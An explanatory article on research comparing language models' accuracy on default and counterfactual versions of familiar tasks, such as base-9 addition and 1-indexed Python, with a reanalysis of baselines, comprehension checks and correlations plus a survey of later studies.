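# Why language models do worse, but not at chance, on counterfactual versions of familiar tasks

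## Default and counterfactual versions of a task

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by continuing the text. Such models can add numbers, write code and solve logic puzzles, but a high score on these tasks doesn't show how the model gets its answers. Its method might also work under other rules, or only for the version of the task that is common in its training text. One way to find out is to change a rule and measure how accuracy changes. For example, a researcher can ask the model to add in base 9 instead of base 10, or to give the output of a program in a variant of Python whose lists start at position 1.

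In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested four models on default and counterfactual versions of 11 tasks. A shorter version of the paper (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) appeared at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

### Tasks, inputs and conditions

The framework treats a task as a function $f_w : X \to Y$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $y$ under conditions $w$, which Wu and colleagues call a "world model". When the task is addition, $x$ is a pair of numbers, $y$ is their sum, and $w$ includes the number base. When the task is programming, $w$ includes operator precedence and the number at which list positions start.

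A task's default condition, $w^{\text{default}}$, is the set of rules that hold in most of the text where the task occurs, such as base 10 for addition. A counterfactual condition, $w^{\text{cf}}$, changes one rule but leaves the general method of solution the same. The model's answer, $h(f, w, x)$, is the continuation to which the model assigns the highest probability after a prompt that describes the task and the conditions. Default accuracy, $D$, is the share of items for which $h(f, w^{\text{default}}, x) = f_{w^{\text{default}}}(x)$, and counterfactual accuracy, $C$, is the share for which the same equation holds with $w^{\text{cf}}$ in place of $w^{\text{default}}$.

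Researchers change $w$ because changing $x$, the usual test of learning, may not give a language model new items. The usual test draws training and test items from the same source and trains the model only on the training items. With text scraped from the web, nobody can be sure that the test items aren't already in the training data, and larger models memorise more of that data. For example, there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers from 10 to 99, so a large enough collection of text could contain most two-digit addition sums.

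Contamination is only part of the problem. A model can correctly answer a sum that wasn't in its training data by using a method that works only in base 10. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Wu, Qiu and colleagues distinguish memorising single instances from overfitting to a variant of the task, which means learning something that fits the training cases too closely to carry over to others. New inputs can expose memorisation, but exposing overfitting requires changing the task's conditions.

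A model with a fully general method should do about as well under $w^{\text{cf}}$ as under $w^{\text{default}}$, and a model whose method is specific to the default should do worse under $w^{\text{cf}}$. This assumes that the two versions are about equally hard, which Wu and colleagues admit they cannot always guarantee. For example, base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and base-9 sums are slightly longer on average. There may be no objective measure of difficulty to settle such cases.

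Wu and colleagues respond to the objection that people also find base-9 sums awkward. They hypothesize that a person who is slow in base 9 can still get the right answer with enough time, and so has the competence even when quick performance is poor. They did not test people on the tasks. They also address the complaint that the result is trivial because models naturally do best on what they have seen most. They agree that it resembles the ordinary gap between training and test scores, but argue that an ideal learner would form a general concept of addition from base-10 examples and use it elsewhere, so it is worth measuring how far a given model falls short of that.

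### 27 + 62 in two bases

In base 10, the columns of a number stand for ones, tens and hundreds. In base 9, they stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones, and the only digits are 0 to 8. The same column-by-column method gives 27 + 62 = 89 in base 10 and 27 + 62 = 100 in base 9.

| Column | Total | In base 10 | In base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 + 2 = nine | write 9, carry nothing | write 0, carry 1 |
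| Left | 2 + 6, plus any carry | eight: write 8, carry nothing | nine: write 0, carry 1 |
| Next | the carry alone | nothing to write | write 1 |
| Result | | 89 | 100 |

Most of the procedure is the same in both bases. One lines up the numbers, starts at the right, adds the two digits and any carry, writes a digit, and moves one column to the left. Only the base $b$ differs, and it determines when to carry and how much to subtract. If the column total $s$ is less than $b$, one writes $s$. If $s$ is $b$ or more, one writes $s - b$ and carries 1. (In the slides, the carry happens when the total is "greater than" the base, which must be a slip, because both columns of their example total exactly nine.) The same procedure works in base 11, where 25 + 68 is 92 rather than the 93 of base 10, because 5 + 8 is thirteen, which is two more than eleven. Wu and colleagues included this base-11 sum,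 worked step by step, as a demonstration in some of their prompts.

Many sums are the same in base 9 and base 10. Of the 81 ordered pairs of base-9 digits, 45 add up to eight or less, and these give the same result in both bases. Likewise, 23 + 41 is 64 in both. A model could do well on a test full of such sums while ignoring the base, so Wu and colleagues kept only expressions whose result differs from the base-10 result. For 27 + 62 in base 9, the default answer, meaning the one that would be correct under the default rule, is 89. This is not a valid base-9 number, since base 9 has no digit 9. A model that always gave the default answer would score zero on these items, so the default-following baseline for the addition task is zero.

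### The eleven tasks

The other tasks follow the same plan, with one rule changed in each.

- Addition: the model adds two two-digit numbers, in base 10 by default and in base 8, 9, 11 or 16 as the counterfactual.
- Code execution: the model works out what a short program prints, either in Python, where the first element of a list has index 0, or in "ThonPy", an invented language that differs from Python only in counting from 1.
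- Code generation: the model writes a program from a description, under the same two indexing rules.
- Basic syntax: the model picks out the main verb and its subject in an English sentence, which comes either in the normal subject-verb-object order or in one of the five other orders.
- Logic: the model decides whether some premises entail a conclusion, where the premises either agree with common sense (corgis are mammals) or contradict it (corgis are reptiles, and reptiles are plants).
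- Spatial reasoning: the model gives coordinates for three objects in a room, with the compass directions either in a conventional layout or swapped, rotated or shuffled.
- Drawing: the model writes code that draws an object such as a house, upright or else upside down or rotated, and it may not call a ready-made rotation function.
- Chord fingering: the model says where to press the strings of a guitar or ukulele to play a chord, in the standard tuning or with one or two strings retuned.
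- Melody: the model names the n-th note of a well-known tune such as "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", in C major or in some other key.
- Chess: the model judges whether a four-move opening is legal, from the usual starting position or with knights and bishops swapped.
- SET, a card game: the model finds the card that completes a trio whose color, shape, shading and number must each be all the same or all different, except that in the counterfactual version exactly two of the cards must share a number.

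All of these changed rules are already in use. Programmers use base 8 and base 16, the languages MATLAB and R count from 1, guitarists retune their lowest string to D, and the swapped knights and bishops occur in a chess variant called Chess 960. "Counterfactual" here means less usual than the default. (Elsewhere in research on language, the word often refers to a different course of events in an otherwise ordinary world.) Wu and colleagues say they did not aim for rules that were absent from the training data. $C$ may therefore include some benefit from training on these rules, and accuracy could be lower still under a rule that never appeared in that data.

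### Models, prompts and the comprehension check

The four models date from 2023 and are now several generations old: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and PaLM-2 from Google. Wu and colleagues used the second-largest PaLM-2 because the largest was not available to the public. All four models are closed, so the researchers had no information about their size, architecture or training data. The claim that a model saw the default version most often is therefore an assumption about text in general, and nobody outside the companies could check it by counting examples in the training data. The open models of the time followed instructions too poorly to give usable answers.

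Each prompt stated the task, the conditions and the input. A base-9 prompt, for example, specified that all numbers were in base 9 and listed the digits. The main experiments gave no worked examples. The researchers ran every task except code generation twice, once with the bare question and once with the added phrase "Let's think step by step", which leads a model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. For code generation, they used only the bare question.

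A model may answer wrongly under a changed rule because it cannot do the task under that rule, or because the prompt did not convey the rule and the model kept using the default, such as base 10. To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues gave each task a comprehension check, a much easier function $g_w$ with an input $x'$ chosen so that the two conditions require different answers: $g_{w^{\text{cf}}}(x') \neq g_{w^{\text{default}}}(x')$. The check describes the conditions in exactly the same words as the main task. For arithmetic, the model must give the next integer, which after 78 is 79 in base 10 and 80 in base 9. Half of the check items end in the highest digit of the base and need a carry, and the other half end in 0 and do not, so a model that always carries will not pass.

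For code, the check is a single list lookup. The expression `["a", "b", "c"][1]` returns "b" in Python but "a" in ThonPy, where indexing starts at 1. The task itself might involve sorting words by the character at index 1, so that the model has to apply the changed rule in the middle of a longer computation.

When a model passes the check but fails the task, it is unlikely to have failed because it misread the prompt. When it fails both, the low score is ambiguous. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks are heuristic, since they relied on intuition to find something simpler than the task. The ThonPy check itself requires evaluating a small program, so a model may fail it even if the rule was clear. In base 9, getting from 78 to 80 takes one carry, while 27 + 62 takes two and some ordinary addition, so a model that gets the first right may still not follow the rule throughout the second.

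### The pattern and four candidate explanations

Across tasks and models, with and without chain of thought, Wu and colleagues found three regularities:

1. $C$ is usually lower than $D$, often by a wide margin.
2. $C$ is usually higher than the guessing baseline, the accuracy of random answers in the required format, which is one half for the yes-or-no chess question and close to zero for a sum.
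3. $C$ and $D$ usually rise and fall together, across harder and easier versions of a task, across types of item and across models.

All three have exceptions. In spatial reasoning, for instance, the model with the best default accuracy also lost the most when the directions changed.

The first regularity is evidence against a general method that works equally well everywhere, and the second is evidence against pure recall of default answers. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting to the default conditions, and they take the correlation as a sign that some of the reasoning transfers. In their view, reasoning and reciting, the two alternatives in their title, can coexist on a continuum.

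That seems a fair summary of the scores, but it doesn't identify the mechanism behind them. A model could fall halfway along such a continuum for at least four quite different reasons, and more than one could apply at once.

The first is partial abstraction, in which the model uses one procedure for both conditions but less reliably under the changed rule. For example, it might use the same column method in both bases but make more errors when it has to carry at nine. The second is prior bias, in which the model has a general procedure that could produce 100, but answers and rules that were frequent in training bias its output toward 89. A third possibility is a default-only route, in which stored sums or a method specialised for base 10 work alongside a general method but don't help once the base changes. The last is conversion, in which the model solves the default version and then translates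 the result. For example, it might find that the fourth note of "Twinkle Twinkle" is G in C major, then shift it to E flat for A flat major.

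## How far counterfactual accuracy lies below default accuracy and above chance

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4, the strongest of the four models overall, scored lower under the changed rule on all eleven tasks. The table shows its accuracy in percent, with chain of thought for every task except code generation. Where a task has several counterfactual conditions, it shows the lowest and highest scores. The last column shows scores on the comprehension check under the changed rule.

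| Task | D | C | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, base 8 | 98.2 | 60.2 | 98.0 |
| Addition, base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Addition, base 11 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 91.0 |
| Addition, base 16 | 98.2 | 74.0 | 100.0 |
| Code execution | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Code generation, all 164 problems | 87.4 | 68.2 | as above |
| Code generation, 53 problems sensitive to indexing | 82.5 | 40.5 | as above |
| Syntax, five word orders | 76.0 | 66.0 to 70.0 | 95.0 to 100.0 |
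| Logic | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Spatial reasoning, six layouts | 98.0 | 9.0 to 71.0 | 100.0 |
| Drawing, three orientations | 86.0 | 47.0 to 52.0 | 87.0 to 99.0 |
| Guitar chords, five tunings | 42.5 | 10.0 to 25.8 | 100.0 |
| Ukulele chords, four tunings | 20.4 | 2.8 to 16.7 | 100.0 |
| Melody, 20 keys | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Chess | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| SET | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

The gap between default and counterfactual accuracy ranges from about 4 points for the easiest altered ukulele tuning to 89 points for a room rotated by 180 degrees. GPT-4 got more than 60% of sums wrong in base 9, but almost none in base 10.

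Some of these figures come from few items. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ items is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is at most 1.6 points for the 1,000 sums in each base but can reach 5 points for a task with 100 items. The syntax gaps of 6 to 10 points are therefore weak evidence on their own. Without chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 88% on normal English and 63% to 68% on the other word orders, a much larger gap of 20 to 25 points. Chain of thought lowered its accuracy on normal English and slightly raised its average accuracy on the other orders.

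Chain of thought had mixed effects on other tasks too. In SET, it raised counterfactual accuracy from 21% to 61%, while default accuracy stayed at 100%. In base 8, it lowered counterfactual accuracy from 82.3% to 60.2%. With the ukulele, it lowered accuracy in the standard tuning from 39.8% to 20.4% but raised it in all four altered tunings.

The size of the gap depends a good deal on the prompt. With 16 worked sums in the prompt, GPT-4's addition accuracy rose to 88.4% in base 9 and to 99.9% in base 8, which matched its accuracy in base 10. But a single example lowered accuracy in base 11 from 56.5% to 25.7%, and also lowered it in base 16. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because these two bases use letters as digits.

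### Uneven difficulty

In at least three tasks, the way the researchers built the items probably added to the gap.

The 81 default items in the logic task were chosen because GPT-4 already believed all their premises and its belief about each conclusion agreed with the correct answer. GPT-4 could have answered all of them from common sense without using the premises. This may have contributed to its $D$ of 98.8%, but common sense no longer helps when a premise is counterfactual, such as "corgis are reptiles".

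In ordinary SET, any two cards determine the third. Under the changed rule, either of two cards could complete the trio. For example, if the first two cards have the numbers 1 and 2, the third may have 1 or 2. Only one of the two candidates is on the table, so the model has to consider both.

The melody task uses 20 counterfactual keys. Six of them, such as E sharp major, need so many sharps or flats that musicians almost never write in them. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the difficulty of spelling the notes.

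None of this applies to addition in base 9 or to Python with 1-based indexing, where GPT-4 also lost a lot of accuracy.

### The other three models

The gap in addition was wider for the weaker models. With chain of thought, GPT-3.5 fell from 99.0% in base 10 to 9.8% in base 9, Claude from 98.7% to 0.9%, and PaLM-2 from 82.2% to 0.6%. On the 53 programming problems that are sensitive to indexing, GPT-3.5 fell from 68.9% to 25.1%, Claude from 47.6% to 15.7%, and PaLM-2 from 29.2% to 7.4%.

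On some tasks, default accuracy was too low to fall much. PaLM-2 gave correct fingerings for only 0.8% of guitar chords in the standard tuning, so its near-zero scores in other tunings provide little evidence about transfer.

$C$ was sometimes higher than $D$. Claude identified the subject and verb more often in all five altered word orders than in normal English, both with and without chain of thought. With chain of thought, it scored 51% on normal English and 57% to 62% on the altered orders. PaLM-2 placed all the objects correctly in 84% of ordinary rooms, 91% of rooms rotated by 180 degrees and 95% of those with north and south swapped. These exceptions are too consistent to dismiss as noise. They may mean that the condition the researchers labelled as the default was not the most familiar one for every model.

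### How much the comprehension checks establish

GPT-4 scored high on the checks, so it is unlikely to have missed the changed rule. This may not be true of the other models, and some checks are harder than others.

A model that counts in base 10 will score 50% on the addition checks, because it will pass the half that need no carry and fail the rest. In base 9, Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%, about what they would have scored by ignoring the base. They may therefore have failed at base-9 sums because they hadn't understood the rule. GPT-3.5's base-8 results are a better test of whether a model can apply a rule it has understood, since it passed 96.5% of the checks but got only 12.6% of the sums right. Likewise, PaLM-2 passed 93.5% of the base-16 checks but solved only 1.2% of the sums with chain of thought and 23.4% without.

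In code execution, GPT-3.5 passed 25.9% of the checks for 1-based indexing and Claude passed 37.3%, compared with over 85% for both under ordinary indexing, so their low scores on the task itself (10.6% and 6.2%) are hard to interpret.

Other checks are easy to pass by copying from the prompt. The spatial prompt defines the four directions as coordinates, and the model only has to repeat those coordinates to pass the check. In the logic check, the model has to pick which of two statements is definitely true, and one of them is a premise from the prompt. A perfect score on these checks shows that GPT-4 could repeat the rule, but it might still fail to apply it when placing three objects in a room.

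A model can also fail a check and do well on the task. With chain of thought, Claude restored only 8% of the check's simple object-verb-subject sentences to normal English, often copying the sentence unchanged instead. Yet in the task itself, it found the main subject and verb in 62% of the longer sentences in that order. The check used sentences like "anna saw john", which make sense whichever person is the subject. The longer sentences came from real English text, where the meaning often shows which noun is the subject. In "had just opened its doors japan to the world", only Japan could have opened its doors. A model could find many subjects this way without applying the word-order rule.

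### Guessing and ignoring the rule

"Above chance" usually means above the guessing baseline. But $C$ shows that a model used the changed rule only if it also exceeds the default-following baseline, which is the score the model would get by ignoring the change. The two baselines can be far apart. In the table below, the default-following baseline is calculated for a model with GPT-4's default accuracy.

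| Task | Guessing baseline | Default-following baseline | GPT-4's C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | near 0 | 0 | 38.6 to 74.0 |
| Code execution | near 0 | 0 | 24.8 |
| Code generation, all problems | near 0 | about 61 | 68.2 |
| Code generation, 53 problems | near 0 | near 0 | 40.5 |
| Spatial reasoning | 16.7 | near 0 | 9.0 to 71.0 |
| Melody | about 14 | near 0 | 44.9 |
| Chess | 50 | about 12 or about 50 | 53.6 |
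| SET | 10 | 0 | 61.0 |

The zeros for addition and code execution arise because the researchers kept only items whose answer changes with the rule. GPT-4's 38.6% in base 9 is therefore evidence that it could use the base. Its 61% in SET is likewise evidence that it could use the changed rule, because no trio is valid under both rules and a random choice among the ten remaining cards would be right 10% of the time.

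In code generation, the guessing baseline can be misleading because ordinary Python code still passes the tests for many of the counterfactual problems. The problems come from HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming exercises, each with a reference solution and tests. When Wu and colleagues ran the reference solutions with lists indexed from 1, 53 failed their tests and 111 still passed.

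Judging by its scores, GPT-4 solved about 90% of those 111 problems under ordinary indexing. If it had ignored ThonPy and written the same programs, it would have scored about $0.90 \times 111/164$, or 61%, on the full set, only 7 points below its actual $C$ of 68.2%. Its 40.5% on the other 53 problems is much better evidence that it adapted to ThonPy, because ordinary programs should nearly all fail there. These figures are approximate, since GPT-4's programs may use list positions where the reference solution does not, or the reverse. With ten attempts per problem, GPT-4 solved 64.9% of the 53 in ThonPy and 93.3% in Python.

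GPT-3.5's counterfactual accuracy $C$ on the full set was 41.8%, but it would have scored about 52% if it had ignored the new rule and written its ordinary programs. On the 111 problems where the reference solution still works under the new rule, its accuracy fell from about 76% to about 50%, perhaps because it changed code that would have worked as it was.

Drawing raises a similar problem. The researchers reversed the requested rotation before asking people to judge each picture, so an object drawn upright by mistake appeared upside down or on its side, which is a clear error for a house but not for a ball. For objects with a normal way up, GPT-4's accuracy with chain of thought fell from 93.1% to between 21.3% and 44.0%, depending on the rotation. For objects without one, it fell from 76.2% to between 58.0% and 69.8%. The combined scores of around 50% therefore include some objects for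 which GPT-4 could have ignored the instruction and still been marked correct.

Some guitar fingerings also stay correct when the tuning changes. The usual D major shape doesn't use the two lowest strings, so it still works when only those strings have been retuned.

In the melody task, a model that picked a random note from the right key would be correct about one time in seven, or 14%. Always naming the keynote would probably do better, since "Row, Row, Row Your Boat" opens with it three times. On the counterfactual keys, the three weaker models scored between 17% and 22%, not much better than such a shortcut, while GPT-4 scored much higher, at 44.9%.

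### Chess and rotated rooms

Chess is the weakest case for accuracy above chance. Guessing gives 50%, and GPT-4's 53.6% on 400 openings is about 1.4 standard errors above that. Random guessing would miss 50% by at least this much about 15% of the time. Without chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 50.0%. No other model reached two standard errors above 50%.

It is less clear what a model would score by following the ordinary rules of chess. According to the appendix, half of the openings are legal only from the usual starting position, and the other half only when knights and bishops are swapped. If the wording of an opening is the same in both conditions, the ordinary rules always give the wrong answer in the counterfactual condition. A model that applied them with GPT-4's default accuracy of 87.8% would score about 12% there, and GPT-4's score of 53.6% would show that it was doing something else.

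The example prompts suggest that the wording does change. The default example contains the moves Be2 and Bc5, with bishops leaving f1 and f8. The counterfactual example relabels the bishops as knights, giving Nfe2 and Nc5. These moves are illegal from either starting position, so a model that ignored the swap would still answer correctly. It would answer wrongly if an opening were legal only after the swap. For example, a knight can move from f1 to g3, but no knight can reach g3 in one move from its usual starting square. A model that applied only the ordinary rules would classify nearly every opening as illegal and score about 50%. If all the items were built like the example, GPT-4's score could result from either guessing or ignoring the swap.

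Random guessing would score 16.7% on the spatial task. Three objects can be placed in four directions in 24 ways, and Wu and colleagues count 4 of these as correct because they score the objects' relative positions. A model that kept the ordinary layout would do worse than guessing. Every altered layout moves at least two of the four directions, and every room uses three, so at least one object would be in the wrong place.

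With chain of thought, GPT-4 beat the guessing baseline by a wide margin only when north and south were swapped, where it scored 71%. It scored 24% with a 90-degree rotation, 23% with east and west swapped, and 13% with either a 270-degree rotation or a random shuffle. It scored 9% with a 180-degree rotation, about two standard errors below the guessing baseline, and 6% on the same rotation without chain of thought, about three standard errors below. Scores this low suggest that GPT-4 favored particular wrong answers, as it would if it kept reverting to the ordinary layout.

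### Models of 2025 and 2026

Work from 2026 shows that changed conditions still cause trouble for newer models, though most of it uses different measures from those of 2023.

The closest comparison is between arithmetic in base 10 and base 7. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave addition and multiplication problems in both bases to eight open reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The numbers had 1 to 10 digits, and each model attempted every problem 32 times. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, an average of 40% of problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. The share was lower for base-10 multiplication and for base-7 addition.

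A model that gets most attempts wrong can still solve nearly every problem at least once in 32 attempts. The smallest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first attempt and 98% within 32. If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1 - p)^{32}$, which is 93% when $p$ is 0.08.

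Extra attempts sometimes helped less. For six-digit multiplication in base 7, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 14% of problems in one attempt and 84% within 32 attempts, where the formula predicts 99%. Some of those problems must have been much harder for the model than others. The smallest model never solved a base-7 multiplication problem with numbers of seven or more digits.

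The models that Liu and colleagues tested have at most 120 billion parameters, so these results do not show how the largest commercial models perform in an unfamiliar base. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) still uses the 2023 addition prompt, in bases 7 and 12, and one of its sample responses correctly gives 66 + 50 as 146 in base 7.

Large commercial models also make mistakes in base 10 when the numbers are long. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested how well models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro add numbers of up to 100 digits when they give only the answer. Most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. A high score on two-digit sums, in any base, would therefore not show that such a model has a fully reliable method of addition.

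In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) altered two well-known games and tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, both from 2025. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. One altered version changes the payoffs to those of the Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates. Another keeps the payoffs and only renames the actions, which tests whether a model responds to the incentives or to familiar words.

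The altered versions of Rock–Paper–Scissors tripled the stakes whenever rock meets paper, reversed which action beats which, or did both. In the ordinary game, the equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. With the stakes tripled, it is to play scissors three fifths of the time and rock and paper one fifth each, which gives every action an expected payoff of zero. A model that still chose evenly would be using the ordinary game's solution.

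Georgousis and colleagues conclude that the models had limited ability to respond to changed incentives and to carry their strategies over to a changed structure. This fits the earlier pattern, but their scores cannot be converted into $D$ and $C$, because a player's points depend on the opponent. Even in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Sonnet 3.7 earned 64 points over 16 rounds by cooperating throughout with a copy of itself. Against an opponent who always defects, the best reply is to defect in every round, which earns only 32.

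Another test changes facts rather than rules. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) asks models the same questions about an original database and one with altered entries, so a model that relies on remembered facts will give wrong answers on the second. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy did not fall on direct lookups, but it fell 10.1 points on questions that required combining tables and 18.9 points on those that required the longest reasoning. Stronger models did better on the altered database but were still less accurate than on the original. The gap is harder to interpret for weaker models, because some had low accuracy on the original database, which left less room for it to fall.

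## How default and counterfactual accuracy vary together

The third regularity is that $C$ tends to be higher where $D$ is higher. This can be measured across easier and harder versions of a task, across items within one version, or across models on the same items. A high correlation in one of these comparisons does not imply a high correlation in another.

Wu and colleagues describe the relationship as strong but give no coefficients. The ones below are calculated from their tables, using Pearson's correlation:

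$$r = \frac{\sum_i (D_i - \bar{D})(C_i - \bar{C})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (D_i - \bar{D})^2 \, \sum_i (C_i - \bar{C})^2}}$$

Here $i$ indexes difficulty levels, item types or models. The value is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

### Longer sums and more missing cards

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 add two-, three- and four-digit numbers, always using chain of thought. The table shows its accuracy in percent. The last column shows the factor by which its odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) fell from two digits to four.

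| Base | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | r with base 10 | Fall in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2 | 87.1 | 83.4 | – | 10.9 times |
| 8 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 24.0 | 0.75 | 4.8 times |
| 9 | 38.6 | 32.2 | 14.6 | 0.86 | 3.7 times |
| 11 | 56.5 | 24.2 | 8.9 | 0.997 | 13.3 times |
| 16 | 74.0 | 33.2 | 9.1 | 0.99 | 28.4 times |

Each of these high correlations is based on only three points. Any two sets of three numbers that both fall from first to last have a correlation of at least 0.5, so these values show little beyond the fact that longer sums are harder in every base.

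GPT-4 scored 83.4% on four-digit addition in base 10. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so it is unlikely to have stored more than a small fraction of the sums. Most of its correct answers must come from some method of calculation, though that method might work only in base 10.

The slow decline in GPT-4's base 10 accuracy as digits were added is weak evidence of memorization, because it depends partly on the choice of scale. Wu and colleagues attribute the slow decline to memorization, since extra digits should matter little if a model has memorized the answers. Measured in percentage points, accuracy did fall least in base 10, by 14.8 points, compared with 24.0 in base 9 and 64.9 in base 16. But GPT-4 started so close to 100% in base 10 that this drop meant nine times as many errors, and its odds of a correct answer fell more in base 10 than in base 8 or base 9.

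Studies that compare accuracy on two test sets often use a scale of this kind. One option is the logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, the logarithm of the odds for an accuracy $a$. Another is the probit, $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, explain that accuracy can follow a straight line only over a limited range because it cannot go below 0 or above 1. The transformed values are unbounded.

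*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) compared the scales on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A straight line relating accuracy on the original test images to accuracy on new ones explained 98.1% of the variance with raw accuracies, 99.6% with probits and 99.8% with logits. The closer fit doesn't show that probits or logits are the correct scale. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that a line with a bend fitted raw accuracies almost as well as a straight line fitted probits, and suggested that the good probit fit may be a coincidence.

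In SET, Wu and colleagues made the task harder by revealing fewer of the three cards. GPT-4's default accuracy was 100% with one card to find, 24% with two and 15% with three. Its counterfactual accuracy was 61%, 6% and 3%. The correlation between the two accuracies is 0.999, but the second and third points are close together and the first is far from both, which pushes $r$ toward 1.

A random guess is also less likely to be right when more cards are missing. The chance is 1 in 10 with one missing card, 1 in 55 with two and 1 in 220 with three. These chances are the same under both rules, so a model that ignored the rules and guessed every time would have an expected correlation of exactly 1.

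### Notes and chords

The melody task has eight tunes, and the model has to name one of the first seven notes. Wu and colleagues use the note's position as a proxy for difficulty. With chain of thought, GPT-4's accuracy in percent was as follows.

| Position of note | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (C major) | 87.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 75.0 | 62.5 |
| C (20 other keys) | 70.0 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 42.5 | 35.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |

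Across the seven positions, the correlation between default and counterfactual accuracy is 0.67, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.95, which includes zero. Each default score comes from only eight items, one for each tune, so a single answer changes it by 12.5 percentage points.

Much of the correlation comes from the first note, and $r$ drops to 0.25 without it. The first note may be easy partly because some of the tunes start on the keynote, and a model can get those first notes right in any key by repeating the name of the key. Without chain of thought, the correlation over all seven positions is 0.45.

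The correlation is stronger for guitar chords. Across ten chord types, with counterfactual accuracy averaged over the five altered tunings, $r$ is 0.88 and the interval is about 0.56 to 0.97. Each type has twelve default items, so these scores are rough too.

Grouping the chords by their number of notes suggests why the correlation is so high.

| Notes in the chord | Types of chord | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
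| 2 | fifth | 75.0 | 38.3 |
| 3 | major, minor, sus2, sus4 | 58.3 | 22.1 |
| 4 | sixth and four kinds of seventh | 23.3 | 9.3 |

An answer counts as correct only if it produces every note of the chord and no others. A chord with more notes gives the model more chances to make a mistake, whatever the tuning or the model's method.

### Items that are hard under both rules

Differences in difficulty can make results under the default and changed rules correlate across items, even if success under one rule doesn't help predict success under the other once difficulty is known. Suppose half the items in a test are easy, with a 0.9 chance of a correct answer under the default rule and a 0.5 chance under the changed rule. The other half are hard, with chances of 0.5 and 0.1. Within each half, the two results are independent.

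Over the whole test, $D$ is 0.7 and $C$ is 0.3. The share of items that the model gets right under both rules is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.25.$$

If the results were independent over the whole test, this share would be $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The correlation between items is therefore

$$r = \frac{0.25 - 0.21}{\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}} = \frac{0.04}{0.21} \approx 0.19.$$

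The model gets 36% of the counterfactual versions right when it solved the default version, and 17% when it didn't. This gap arises only because easy and hard items are mixed together, not because of transfer from one rule to the other.

In the same example, the correlation is 0 across items of equal difficulty, 0.19 across all items in the test, and 1 across the average scores for the two halves. Averaging removes the randomness in individual answers, so correlations across types of item can be much higher than correlations across individual items.

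To test whether default and counterfactual accuracy are linked beyond the effect of difficulty, a researcher needs the same item under both rules and a way to compare items of similar difficulty. Wu and colleagues drew their addition problems separately for each base, so these can't be paired. Their programming and logic problems are paired, but the published tables give only the total score under each condition.

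Conversion can also produce a correlation, because the model has to solve the default version first. If it recalls the wrong note in C major, shifting that note to another key will normally give a wrong answer too, so $C$ will be low wherever $D$ is low. This can happen even if the model has no method that works directly in the other key.

### Better and worse models

On the 53 programming problems that are sensitive to indexing, the four models rank in the same order in Python and ThonPy, and their scores in the two have a correlation of 0.97. With only four models, the approximate 95% interval for that correlation is 0.2 to almost 1. With chain of thought, the correlation is 0.997 in the logic task and 0.93 in SET, also over four models. In SET, Claude and PaLM-2 had almost the same default accuracy (64% and 62%) but quite different counterfactual accuracy (35% and 13%).

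Models with default accuracy close to 100% can still differ widely in counterfactual accuracy. Without chain of thought, all four models scored between 98.7% and 100% on two-digit addition in base 10, but between 6.4% and 82.3% in base 8. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 100.0% in base 10, but in base 8 GPT-4 scored 82.3% and GPT-3.5 scored 8.3%. A correlation calculated from these scores would depend on about one percentage point of variation in default accuracy. Longer sums might have separated the models in base 10, but Wu and colleagues report results on longer sums only for GPT-4.

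Scores near the guessing baseline cause the opposite problem. With chain of thought, default accuracy in chess ranged from 48.5% to 87.8%, but counterfactual accuracy stayed between 48.9% and 53.6%. If every model is guessing under the changed rule, the differences in $C$ are noise.

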